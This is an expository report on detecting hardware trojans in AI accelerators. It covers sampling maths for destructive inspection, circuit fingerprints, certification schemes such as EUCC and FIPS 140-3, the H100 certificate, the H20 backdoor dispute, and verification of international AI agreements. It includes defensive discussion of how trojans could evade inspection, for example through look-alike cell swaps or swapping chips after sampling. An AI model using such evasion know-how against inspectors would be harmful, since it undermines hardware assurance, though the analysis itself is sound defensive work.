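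The claim that these trojans defeat inspection is therefore too strong, but finding them is expensive. Sugawara and colleagues estimate that the contact layer takes up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. They used a small chip built for the purpose, and *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the method as extremely difficult in practice for large modern designs. Dorschel and colleagues left it out of their study because of the likely cost of good images across a whole die.

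Engineers are still improving the technique. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes a machine that combines the ion beam and the microscope, because carrying a sample through the air from one to the other contaminates it.

### From a small test chip to a data-centre GPU

Published research is several generations behind current AI chips. Of the papers Karadağ and colleagues surveyed that name the manufacturing process, most used chips from the 180 nm to 28 nm generations, which entered production between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered chips at 22 nm or below, and none covered the newest type of transistor, which manufacturers introduced around 2022. Government and commercial laboratories may be further ahead, but they publish little.

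Large chips are also harder to examine. Photographing the 0.96 square millimetres examined on the 28 nm chip took about 36 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to photograph a die of 800 square millimetres. With the same rate of false alarms per unit of area, the examination would produce about 300,000 false alarms. Chips with smaller features need finer images, and halving the width of each pixel takes four times as many images. Microscopes designed for chips would be faster, and a laboratory could use several at once.

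Those figures cover only the layer that contains the cells. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Each processor and memory die in a data-centre GPU's package also needs its own preparation and design file, and some of the files belong to other companies. The laboratory will need several copies of the chip because a mistake in stripping a layer can't be undone.

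Look-alike cells may also be more common on newer chips. Similarity between cell types averaged 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older chips but 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue, though a single set of 28 nm cells is weak evidence for it.

### How many chips to open

Suppose that a share q of a large delivery is altered, and an inspector opens n chips chosen at random. The formula for waking a trigger with random inputs also gives the chance of finding at least one altered chip:

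chance of a catch = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Requiring a 95% chance and solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

If 1% of the chips are altered, n has to be at least 2.9957 ÷ 0.01005, or 298.1, so the inspector must open 299 chips. If 0.1% are altered, the number is 2,995. Dividing 3 by the share of altered chips gives a quick approximation.

The size of the delivery barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. For a small delivery, the formula slightly overstates how many chips need to be opened. For example, if 10 chips out of 1,000 are altered, opening 258 is enough.

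At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, opening 299 chips would destroy about $9 million of hardware, and opening 2,995 would destroy about $90 million. Even if all 299 chips in a sample were sound, a delivery of 100,000 could still contain several hundred altered chips.

### A change to every chip and a change to one

A foundry prints circuits with masks, which work like stencils, so altering a mask changes every chip printed with it. An inspector can then find the change by opening just one of those chips, provided that the images reveal it. Sampling therefore strongly deters mass alteration, because careful examination of any one chip could expose the whole operation.

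If only one chip in 100,000 contains a trojan, opening 299 gives a 0.3% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require opening 95,000. The attacker could also swap in the altered chip after the inspection, and then no sample would contain it.

The inspector's chances also depend on where the sample comes from. Suppose a foundry makes a million chips and alters all 1,000 that go to one customer. An inspector who samples the foundry's whole output has to open 2,995 chips, because only 0.1% of them are altered. The targeted customer could expose the trojan by opening one of its own chips. Other customers could open their entire deliveries and find nothing wrong, so their results would not reassure the targeted customer.

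### When the microscope misses a change

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every altered chip in the sample. If the images reveal the change only with probability d, each opened chip has a q × d chance of exposing it, so q × d replaces q in the formula. The table gives the number of chips needed for a 95% chance of detecting the change, assuming that misses on different chips are independent.

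| Share of chips altered | Every change found | 90% found | 50% found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 29 | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,328 | 5,990 |

Misses on different chips are plausibly independent when dust or a scratch hides the change, because the dirt will fall somewhere else on the next chip. They are not independent when the attacker swaps two cells that look identical. The change is then invisible in the images of every chip, so opening more chips will not help. If there were a 50% chance that the attacker had used such a swap, no sample could give more than a 50% chance of detecting the change.

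False alarms are also easier to rule out if every chip is altered than if only one is. A change made to every chip appears at the same position in each image, whereas dust does not, so comparing two opened chips removes most false alarms. If only one chip in the sample is altered, its trojan appears once, as a speck of dust does, so the inspector has to examine every alarm closely. At the 28 nm chip's rate of 360 alarms per chip, a sample of 299 would produce more than 100,000 alarms.

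### Proposals to inspect AI chips at random

Baker and colleagues propose stripping and scanning a random sample of AI chips to help states verify agreements on AI, and list this among the technically ambitious options. Inspectors could trust neither the chip's designer nor its foundry, so they would need to check both that the chip matches its design and that the design has no backdoor.

A laboratory could save time by scanning only the most important parts of a chip, such as a security module, or by using many electron beams at once. It could also strip many copies of the chip to different depths and scan all the layers in parallel.

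This last option works well for a change present in every chip, but it is much weaker for a rarer change because the laboratory sees only one layer of each chip. If 1% of chips have a change on a single layer, the inspector needs 299 chips for that layer, and covering 100 layers would take 29,900 chips.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes random inspections that leave the chip intact. An inspector would confirm the chip's serial number, read a log of the AI models it has trained and look for signs of physical tampering. Using a version of the same formula, Shavit estimates that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year, out of 10 million worldwide, for a 90% chance of detecting a large training run within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors.

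At that scale, the inspections have to be non-destructive, since opening the chips would use up 2.3% of the world's stock every year. But Shavit's inspectors would look for damage caused by the chip's owner, and could not see a trojan that the foundry had built into the silicon.

### Using a fingerprint to reach the unopened chips

A circuit fingerprint could extend the results to unopened chips. Agrawal and colleagues measure the sample chips before opening them, then use those measurements as the reference for the rest.

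For this to work, the images must be good enough to rule out a trojan in the sample, because the reference will include any trojan the inspector misses. The seller must not choose the sample or know in advance which chips will be in it. The opened chips must also come from the same production runs as the rest, and the inspector has to measure all the chips under the same conditions.

Even then, a matching fingerprint is much weaker evidence than a clean set of images. The smallest trojan detected in the simulations of Agrawal and colleagues was 10,000 times smaller than the chip. On the 28 nm chip, a trojan of that relative size would be about 150 cells, whereas the microscope found changes to single cells. An unopened chip could therefore match the reference and still contain a trojan that the microscope would have revealed.

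The fingerprint may be more useful for choosing which chips to open. In the earlier power example, the better test flagged 1% of sound chips and about 37% of altered ones. Suppose 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 are altered, and the laboratory can recognise an altered chip when it opens one. The test would flag about 104 chips, and opening all of them would give a 99% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Opening 104 chips at random would give a chance of about 10%.

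If only one chip in the delivery were altered, choosing by fingerprint would raise the chance of finding it from 1% to 37%. This large improvement against a targeted attack depends on the trojan disturbing the measurements as much as the one in the example. If its effect can't be distinguished from normal process variation, choosing by fingerprint is no better than choosing at random.

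## What a certificate can claim when testing is limited

Factory tests, fingerprints and inspections of opened samples each give partial evidence about a chip. An accredited body can weigh this evidence and issue a certificate, so that buyers do not have to repeat the work. The certificate normally applies to a product type, meaning a design and a way of making it, so a buyer needs further evidence that the individual chips they receive match that type.

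### From security target to certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software. The European Union applies it through a scheme called EUCC, which has its rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). An evaluation has four main steps:

1. The maker writes a security target, which sets out the security requirements that the product should meet. It may follow a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a category such as passport chips.
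2. The maker gives an accredited laboratory the evidence required for the chosen level of assurance, including source code where necessary.
3. The laboratory tests the product, searches for weaknesses and reports its findings.
4. A certification body checks the report against the evidence and issues the certificate.

Makers cannot certify their own products under EUCC. The certificate must specify whether it covers the whole product or only parts of it. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to publish the security target, so a buyer can see what the maker asked the laboratory to examine.

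EUCC has five levels of vulnerability analysis, each assuming a more capable attacker than the last. The top two are normally open only to smart cards and similar devices, hardware in security boxes such as payment terminals, and a few products with a listed protection profile. A data-centre GPU fits none of these groups, so certifying the whole chip at those levels would take special approval from a national authority. The scheme has a handbook for chips, ENISA's *Application of Common Criteria to integrated circuits* (2025), but the regulation lists it under smart cards.

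FIPS 140-3 is a four-level US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. According to Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications*, a module is everything inside a stated boundary that performs cryptographic operations. A module may be only one part of a product, such as an encryption card in a server.

SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, is a lighter scheme for the chips and software in small connected devices. Its lowest level is a self-assessment. At level 2, a laboratory attacks the product without seeing its source code, and from level 3 up it also sees the code.

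| Scheme | Access to the design | Production sites | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria and EUCC | More at higher levels, including source code where necessary | Audits at higher levels | Tests against more capable attackers at higher levels, if the security target covers physical attack |
| FIPS 140-3 | Design documents and source code or circuit descriptions for the module | No factory audit | Signs of tampering must be visible from level 2, with stronger protection from level 3 |
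| SESIP | Source code from level 3 | Usually no audit at lower levels | Tests only if the maker claims resistance |

None of these schemes is designed to search every circuit of a large chip for trojans. A laboratory might find one while examining a security function, but it has no reason to look in parts that the security target leaves out.

### The H100's certificate

At least one data-centre AI chip, Nvidia's H100, holds a security certificate. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces that the chip has passed FIPS 140-3 at level 2, under certificate 5446. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026, so the H100's certificate was probably issued around the end of that month.

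The H100 joined the list of modules under test on 22 February 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, about two years and five months before it received the certificate. The chip had been on the market since late 2022, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, so customers used it for more than three years without the certificate.

The certificate names the whole GPU, but the standard is about cryptography, including how a module generates and stores keys. A trojan in the circuits that multiply matrices could leave all the test results unchanged. In NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026), the US and Canadian authorities validate the "testing results" of the listed modules, and NIST (2026) adds that its certification mark does not imply endorsement of the product.

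Other entries are narrower. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) shows that a cryptographic module called Nvidia Vera PSC entered review in September 2026. PSC stands for Platform Security Controller, which Nvidia defines as a security engine embedded in some of its devices. NIST's *IUT List* (2026) shows that AMD's Versal was still under test in late November. Nvidia also has a Common Criteria certificate, listed in sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, but it covers a program for cars, not a chip.

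A chip maker could also certify only the security block. The European Commission recommends a protection profile for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip. Such a certificate would provide useful evidence about the keys and the start-up process, but almost none about the rest of the die.

### Five premises behind one chip

Suppose that an operator wants to conclude from a certificate that a particular chip in a server is free of malicious changes. The conclusion depends on five premises:

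1. The design contains no malicious functions.
2. The sample that the laboratory evaluated matches the design.
3. The delivered chip matches the sample.
4. The chip has not changed since delivery.
5. Updates have preserved all of this.

If p₁ is the operator's confidence in the first premise, and each later p is the confidence in a premise when all the earlier ones hold, then:

confidence in the chip = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

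With 95% confidence in each of the five premises, the combined confidence is only 77%. If four of the figures are 99% and the fifth is 60%, the result is about 58%. Raising the four strong ones to 100% would bring it only to 60%, while raising the weak one to 90% would bring it to 86%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for an AI chip, but they show why more testing of an already well-tested security block may add little to the overall confidence.

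### The design contains no malicious functions

A laboratory can read the source code, run directed tests and check formal proofs of selected properties. Under EUCC it can do so in confidence, so the maker does not have to give its code to customers or competitors. These checks provide the best evidence available about a closed design, but the customer has to trust the laboratory's judgement.

The maker also supplies most of that evidence. A dishonest maker could hand over clean code and send a different design to the foundry, or disguise a backdoor as an ordinary bug. Even an honest maker may lack the full source code for some of the circuit blocks it bought.

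Sisejkovic and colleagues say a formal guarantee would require a complete formal description of the hardware, a formal description of the method that detects or prevents trojans, and a proof that the method succeeds. They found in 2023 that nobody had yet defined a formal process for ensuring trustworthy hardware across the whole supply chain, and they planned their research recommendations over 10 to 15 years. Their programme also assumes that the design's owner is honest. It leaves out customers who order a chip from a designer they do not trust, which is the position of most GPU buyers.

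### The sample matches the design

The laboratory can open a sample chip and compare it with the layout file, as Puschner and colleagues did. An evaluator who has reviewed only the source code would also need to check that the design software correctly translated that code into the layout.

Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem how to check whether a scanned layout matches the code that describes the hardware. With a solution, an evaluator would not have to trust the design software. Until then, the evaluator has to repeat the conversion from code to layout with the same tools and settings, or trust the maker's layout.

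Another weakness is that, in a Common Criteria evaluation, the maker provides the product for testing. A maker that wanted to deceive the laboratory could send unaltered chips and sell altered ones.

### The delivered chip matches the sample

Under EUCC, the maker promises that products it sells as certified are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. This is a clear legal commitment, but it does not involve measuring the chips. Because process variation makes every chip slightly different, "strictly identical" has to mean that the circuits are the same.

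Each year, national authorities check at least 4% of certificates, not 4% of chips. The authority chooses by risk and tells the certificate holder which products it has selected. If it chose at random, at 4% a year, a certificate with the maximum normal life of five years would have an 18% chance of selection in that time. The review concentrates on new threats and on evidence about how the maker develops the product. The procedure does not require anyone to buy chips on the open market and open them.

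Buyers who want evidence about their own delivery therefore have to collect it themselves by opening a random sample of the chips and checking the rest with circuit fingerprints.

The 2025 amendment also lets a certification body issue one certificate for a product series, whose members serve the same security needs but may differ in design, hardware or firmware. This saves the maker from repeating nearly identical evaluations, but a buyer should check which member of the series the laboratory tested.

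### The chip has not changed since delivery

When testing is limited, signed attestation, identity fingerprints and seals each provide evidence against different kinds of tampering. Edgeless Systems explains that Nvidia's own certificate authority issues the certificate for the H100's attestation key. A valid signature is therefore good evidence against tampering by a counterfeiter or a dishonest cloud provider, but poor evidence against tampering by Nvidia or someone who has taken over its certificate authority.

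"Certificate" has two meanings here. The certificate for an H100's key identifies an individual chip, while a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers a product type. Neither is evidence that anyone has examined the individual chip for trojans.

EUCC requires monitoring after a certificate is issued, but this monitoring relies mostly on reported problems. Makers follow vulnerability reports, and certification bodies consider those reports along with user complaints. This process would not reveal that a technician had tampered with a single server.

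### Updates preserve the evidence

The European Commission calls a change minor if it does not weaken the assurance behind the certificate, and major if it may. A minor change needs only a maintenance report, while a major one needs a new evaluation, which can reuse earlier results that still apply. Several minor changes can together count as a major one.

If the certificate covers the maker's procedure for issuing patches, the maker may release a patch for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still evaluating it. The maker has five working days to submit the patch. Early release is sensible because waiting would leave customers exposed, but in the meantime certified products may run code that no outsider has examined.

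Whoever controls the key that signs a chip's firmware can add a function that the chip lacked when the laboratory tested it. Even a perfect examination of the silicon would not prevent this, unless the owner could refuse updates or have each one inspected first.

### Certifying the factory

One response to the limits of testing is to certify how a chip is made. The laboratory visits the sites where engineers design the chip, produce the masks, process the wafers and assemble the package. One site audit can serve many products. TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* says the major certification bodies will keep accepting established audits under the new EUCC scheme.

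A document for two factories in Wuxi, China, shows what such an audit assumes. Fei (2025), in *Site Security Target of Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited*, names the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI as the certification body and a private company, SERMA, as the laboratory. The factories process wafers for smart cards and other security products. The threats in the document include:

- burglars, some of them professionals with special equipment
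- hackers who try to change the production process
- untrained staff who mix up products by accident
- employees who accept a bribe or give in to extortion
- thieves who intercept a shipment

The measures against them include layered access controls, separate networks and rules that two employees must enter a sensitive area together. These would make it considerably harder for an outsider or a single employee to plant a trojan. But the list of threats does not include the company itself. Its own committee is responsible for security at the site, so the audit gives little protection if the management, or a government that can give it orders, wants to alter the chips.

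Audits may also miss part of the supply chain. One device may contain parts from dozens of plants, so for hardware in security boxes, ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) did not require evaluators to visit every factory that made components such as chips and memory. They had to visit the sites for development, final assembly and the loading of the first keys. A new version, ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2025), has applied since December 2025.

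Process certification is strong against an intruder who changes a few chips, which sample testing is likely to miss. It is weak against a manufacturer that changes every chip, but sampling detects that well, so the two methods work well together as long as the samples come from the buyer's own deliveries.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Engineers use similar documents, called safety cases, for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants.

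For an AI chip, the main claim might be that the accelerator is suitable for reading medical scans under a doctor's supervision. The smaller claims could follow the five premises, with one more about what happens if those premises fail. If nobody has inspected the memory stacks, for instance, the case would have to state that openly and explain why it is tolerable. A pass-or-fail certificate can hide this kind of gap in a long technical annex.

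The flexibility is also a danger, because a team that wants approval may collect evidence for a conclusion it has already reached. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died, found that its safety case was largely based on the assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Arguing that an AI chip must be clean because no trojan has ever appeared in one would be the same mistake. A useful precaution is to pay a separate team to attack the case, and to publish any objections that remain unanswered.

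### Designs made for inspection

Designers can make some of the premises easier to check. They can leave out cells that look alike under a microscope, as Dorschel and colleagues recommend, or publish the design of the security block so that outsiders can examine it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions two open-source roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as candidates for a processor that would supervise an AI chip.

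Sisejkovic and colleagues also review functional filler cells. Layout software normally fills a chip's empty areas with inactive cells, which an attacker could replace with a trojan. Filling these areas instead with working gates that form a testable circuit makes this harder, because removing any of the gates should cause the test to fail.

Some protective methods work against each other. Layout camouflaging makes different gates look the same so that a competitor cannot copy the chip from photographs, but it also prevents an inspector from telling the gates apart in photographs. A company that wants both secrecy and outside inspection would have to give the inspector extra information or decide which parts of the chip need which protection.

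The finished chip still has to be checked even if its design is open, and these methods come too late for GPUs already in use. They are most realistic for a small block of the chip, such as a security controller. A certifier could examine the controller far more thoroughly than a whole GPU, although the result would apply only to the controller.

### Narrower claims

A certifier with limited evidence can make a smaller claim. "This chip contains no trojan" is beyond anyone's ability to establish for a modern GPU. The following statements are not:

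- The laboratory opened 299 chips from this delivery, chosen at random by the buyer, and found no change of the kinds it can detect.
- The chip's signature was valid, and its firmware matched version 12, at start-up on a given day.
- In 10,000 randomly chosen calculations, the accelerator agreed with a chip of a different design.

Each claim states what somebody did and when, so a reader can judge how much to rely on it. If the first claim is true, it is also unlikely that 1% or more of the delivered chips have a detectable change.

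A narrow claim makes more work for the buyer. People tend to shorten a careful statement to "certified", and sellers have an incentive to encourage this. EUCC tries to prevent it by allowing makers to advertise a product as certified only within the scope of the certificate. Someone must also bear the risk that a narrow claim doesn't cover. A hospital might accept that risk for a chip that sorts images for later review, but refuse it for one that controls a device without supervision.

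### A certificate that lasts only while fingerprints match

A certifier could make a chip's certificate conditional on its fingerprints instead of issuing it for five years. An inspector would enrol each chip's fingerprints at delivery and measure them again at intervals, and that chip's certificate would lapse if a reading strayed too far from the reference. EUCC has no such arrangement. It allows a certification body to suspend a certificate, normally for up to 42 days, but the suspension applies to the product type. A conditional certificate would need a register of individual chips.

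One of the practical problems has already affected some of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. A repair that permanently switches off their faulty memory channels also changes the values that attestation checks. Nvidia warned that older drivers did not recognise the new values and reported a mismatch, although the GPUs were sound. It advised owners to install a newer driver and, until then, to use its notice to confirm with their security teams that the failure had a harmless cause.

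Under a conditional certificate, these GPUs would have lost their certification because of a legitimate repair. The certifier would need a way to approve new reference values, which an attacker would try to abuse, for example by claiming that an altered GPU had only been repaired. In the Hopper case, the owner had to take Nvidia's word about which changes were harmless. That is reasonable when the suspect is an intruder, but it is circular if Nvidia itself is under suspicion.

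Somebody also has to choose how large a mismatch ends the certificate. Let q be the share of chips that are altered, F the cost of withdrawing a sound chip, and M the cost of missing an altered one. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the certifier should withdraw a chip when:

probability of the reading if altered ÷ probability of the reading if sound > F × (1 − q) / (M × q)

Suppose that one chip in 100,000 is altered, that withdrawing a sound chip costs $5,000, and that missing an altered one causes $50 million of damage. The certifier should then act on any reading that is more than about ten times as likely from an altered chip as from a sound one.

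Now suppose the maker sets the threshold but would have to pay only 1% of the damage. Its M is then $500,000, and the limit rises to about 1,000, so it would keep certifying chips that its customers would want withdrawn. A customer who paid nothing for false alarms would make the opposite error. Who sets the threshold and who pays for mistakes therefore have to be decided together.

An independent body could choose the threshold and publish its reasons, but it would not know how often an altered data-centre GPU gives a certain reading, which the formula requires. It could measure this for normal chips by testing unaltered ones, but the figure for altered chips depends on a trojan that nobody has seen. The body could honestly publish a false-alarm rate and a miss rate for the trojans it had tried, but not a miss rate for trojans in general.

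Existing schemes contain little that would help a customer harmed by a missed alteration. NIST does not endorse the modules on its list. Under EUCC, a maker that breaks its commitments can lose the certificate, but this does not compensate anyone for a model's wrong answers. A contract could make the maker responsible for changes before delivery, the owner for tampering afterwards, and the monitoring company for alarms it failed to report. Fingerprints would help to assign responsibility if a chip stopped matching between two checks, but they would help little with a trojan already present at enrolment.

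### China's questions about the H20

A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to prove that a chip has no hidden function. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor with the summons.

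Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building in such features would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit.

That month, after Nvidia's denial, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, and Reuters reported that Nvidia had asked some suppliers to suspend work on it. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional monitoring software that customers could install and that could also help them locate their GPUs. It again denied that its hardware contained a kill switch.

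The regulator could have proved its case with one repeatable demonstration, such as a message that shut down an H20 from outside, but Nvidia had no equivalent test. If Nvidia had opened its source code to Chinese evaluators, they would still have needed evidence that the chips matched the code. If it had let them strip a sample chip, they would have needed its layout files, and the sample would have revealed little about a chip altered for one customer. Even after a convincing hardware examination, Nvidia would still have controlled future firmware.

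China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China, but these motives were weak evidence either way because they don't affect what is in the circuit. The public evidence did not prove the allegation and was not enough to verify the denial completely.

A Chinese operator could still have reduced the risk without settling the argument. Remote control needs a signal, so keeping the GPUs off outside networks and inspecting every update would have blocked the most obvious routes for one. These steps would not have stopped a timer inside the chip or a trigger hidden in ordinary data.

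### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

In May 2025, U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. As introduced, the bill directed the Commerce Department to require location verification for export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also have required exporters to report signs of diversion or tampering.

A location check does not have to include a switch that disables the chip. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish location verification, in which a chip provides evidence of where it is, from offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. They suggest that reliable location checks could let governments avoid extending export controls to more countries, since owners could show that their chips had not been diverted.

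A buyer who distrusts the US government may not find the difference reassuring, because both mechanisms let an outsider influence the chip or learn something about it. Certification could help a little if the maker disclosed the function in the public security target. A laboratory could then test who can request the location, how precise the answer is, and whether the same circuit can do anything else. These tests would not show that the chip has no second, undisclosed function.

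### When neither side trusts the maker

The same problem is more serious in proposals for international agreements on AI. If two rival states agreed to limit how they train AI models, each would want to check the other's data centres. If one state's companies had designed the chips in both states' data centres, the other state would fear a backdoor, and the first might fear that the chips' owner had tampered with the monitoring.

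An ordinary certificate helps only if both states trust the laboratory, the certification body and the evidence. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification that depend on different things. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use external devices, one to copy data passing between chips and the other to measure traits such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

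Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for the layer inside the chips, and say that states might have to replace insecure chips. External devices avoid part of this difficulty because both states can examine a simple device before installing it, and can attach some versions to existing chips. The devices still need development, and Baker and colleagues expect that, until substantial research has been done, a determined state could get around both the internal and the external layers. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

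External measurement can support a method called compute accounting. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 720 hours in a month, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours. The owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors confirm enough of the declared work to account for 6.9 million chip-hours. The remaining 300,000 would be too few for a forbidden training run that needs 2 million. The inspectors need a trustworthy count of the chips and a sound estimate of how much work each can do, but they don't have to prove that any chip is free of trojans.

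Confirming the declared work means repeating parts of it on other computers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call for a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. They describe this as a tall order. The original question also applies to the chips in that data centre, since somebody has to make them. One possible answer is to repeat each sample on chips from both states and investigate any disagreement.

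Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. They see physical access as a substitute for much of the missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, since a cable is easier to check than a processor. In one example, 128 chips have fast links to one another, but their connection to the outside is too slow for large-scale training and still fast enough to send out a model's answers.

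Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that those most necessary for treaties were also the least developed. These include meters inside the chip that count its calculations. The H100 already has performance counters that could serve as a cheap substitute, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner, who could access them through the firmware. Secure meters might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. External power monitoring is available now for rough checks, but Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms about AI training.

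Ansari also argues that states should not wait for tamper-proof hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, relies on making tampering evident. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to investigate, though it does not prove that a state has diverted nuclear material. This standard is more achievable for AI chips and suits fingerprints well, but it works only against tampering after the first inspection. O'Gara and colleagues also describe protection against physical attacks by states as an open challenge, even for the hardware that would do the monitoring.

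Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that an agreement may also fail if states merely think it likely that a rival has subverted the monitoring. They might then demand to see everything that runs on the chips, which would expose commercial and military secrets. As a last resort, states could switch off their own chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. The inspectors don't need to trust a chip's designer or foundry to check that it has no power, but the owner can't use the chip while it is off.
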